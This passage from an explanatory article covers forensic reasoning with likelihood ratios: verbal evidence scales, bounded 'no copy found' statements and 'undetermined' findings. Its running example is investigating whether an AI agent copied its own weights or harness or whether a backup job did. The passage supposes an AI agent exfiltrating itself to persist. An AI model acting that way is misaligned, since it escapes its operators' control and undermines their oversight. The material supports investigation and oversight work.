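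A record's reliability also limits how large its ratio can be. If a log has a 5% chance of wrongly naming the agent when an ordinary process made the copy, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20, however clear the entry looks.

### Wording the conclusion

ENFSI provides a sample scale for putting ratios into words. The statements in the last column are invented examples.

| Ratio | Support | Example |
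|---|---|---|
| 1 | None either way | "The matching hash doesn't help to show whether the agent or the backup made the copy." |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | "The time of the copy is slightly more probable if the agent made it than if the backup did." |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | "The backup history provides moderate support for the backup rather than the agent." |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | "The process lineage is appreciably more probable if the agent made the copy than if the backup did." |
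| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | "The audit and flow records together are much more probable if the agent sent the file than if the backup did." |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | Requires records that would wrongly point to the agent less than once in 10,000 cases |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Hard to justify for most software logs |

For a ratio of 1 to 50, the investigator reverses the explanations and reports moderate support for the backup explanation. Each statement names both explanations, because ENFSI warns that readers may otherwise take "weak support" for one as support for the other.

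Courts already receive digital evidence in this form. In Communications of the ACM, Casey cites a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart over a laboratory's computer system. The experts reported that the traces were "extremely more probable" if somebody had used a secure-erase tool in January 2019 than if the tool's use could not be dated more precisely.

If the ratio is uncertain, the report can give a range. *Communicating uncertainty*, from the forensic research centre LRCFS in Dundee, includes an example in which the findings support one account 10 to 100 times more than another.

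The phrase "consistent with" is best avoided because it is true of almost everything. Biedermann and Vuille give the example of buying a lottery ticket, which is consistent with winning but also with losing, which is far more likely. In a set of slides, Casey advises against "seems to be" and "could be" for similar reasons, and also against flatly stating that somebody did something. "The audit records show that a shell started by the gateway ran `cp`" is an observation, but "The agent copied itself" is a conclusion, and the report should explain how the investigator reached it.

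### What "no copy" requires

"I found none of the material" is a fact, according to the Forensic Science Regulator, but "None of the material was present" may not be. An investigator who writes "no copy exists" is claiming to know about every disk in the world. A defensible finding has limits:

> "We found no copy of the weights on the 14 machines that the agent's account could reach between Friday 16:00 and Monday 09:00. The search could detect renamed, split and reduced-precision copies, but not encrypted ones."

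To support this statement, the investigator must have checked that the list of machines is complete and that the search works. The investigator can test the search by placing a renamed, split copy of the model on one machine and seeing whether a colleague's search finds it. Negative results from independent records also strengthen the finding. If the disk search would detect a copy 95% of the time and the flow records would detect one 80% of the time, finding nothing in either gives a likelihood ratio of 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 to 100.

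The report can draw a stronger conclusion when the agent had no way to make the copy. The Forensic Science Regulator allows a categorical opinion where logic excludes the alternatives. If the weights were only on a provider's servers and the agent could do nothing there except send requests, the report can say that the agent didn't copy them. The agent may still have copied its harness and notes.

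### When "undetermined" is right

If an investigator doesn't know enough to assign even a rough ratio, ENFSI says that no proper evaluation is possible. This differs from a ratio of 1, where the investigator understands the finding and knows that it doesn't help decide between the explanations. The report can still describe what happened and list possible explanations, without suggesting that the evidence favours one.

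"Undetermined" is also the right finding when reasonable estimates lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the engineer has a matching hash and the agent's statement that it backed itself up, but no process records or backup history. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior, and calling the agent "probably responsible" would only report the engineer's starting assumption.

"Undetermined" should apply to a particular question, not to the whole investigation. There may be strong evidence that a copy exists even though its origin is undetermined. The operator doesn't have to wait for an answer before acting. Replacing a key takes little effort, so a 5% chance that another agent has it may be enough reason to replace it.

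### Do the numbers give false precision?

Graeme Horsman, a digital forensics researcher, argued in 2020 that the field should stop trying to quantify uncertainty. Horsman considered any figure arbitrary and potentially misleading because there were no suitable data on how often different actions leave a given trace. Horsman instead proposed a scale of verbal descriptions, ranging from "impossible" to "conclusive fact".

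Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism*, argue that a personal probability isn't arbitrary if the expert can justify it from experiments, published data or documented experience. They also point out that the method doesn't need exact figures. An expert can say which explanation makes a finding more probable, or estimate how many times more probable to the nearest factor of ten. Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. They cite an example in which the possible meanings of "could have" ranged from 1 in 3 to 1 in 3 million.

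A related dispute is over whether a decision-maker should adopt a likelihood ratio that reflects an expert's own judgements. Lund and Iyer (2017) questioned this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Response to "Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Evidence"*, thought the objection misunderstood the method but agreed that nobody should accept an expert's ratio without examining it.

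Horsman's concern about data is justified for AI agents, because investigators have very few past cases from which to estimate how often process lineage misleads them. A report that gave "80%" without its inputs would overstate what is known. It is better to vary the inputs, which ENFSI also recommends, and see which conclusions stay the same.

In the `/archive` case, suppose the prior odds are between 1 to 500 and 1 to 5, and the lineage ratio is between 50 and 1,000. The probability that the agent made the copy then ranges from 9% to 99.5%, so the engineer should look for more evidence before blaming the agent on the lineage alone. If the engineer instead finds the older backup job, with a ratio between 1 to 200 and 1 to 10, the probability is at most 2%. The engineer can then report that the backup is the far more likely explanation without having to choose exact figures.
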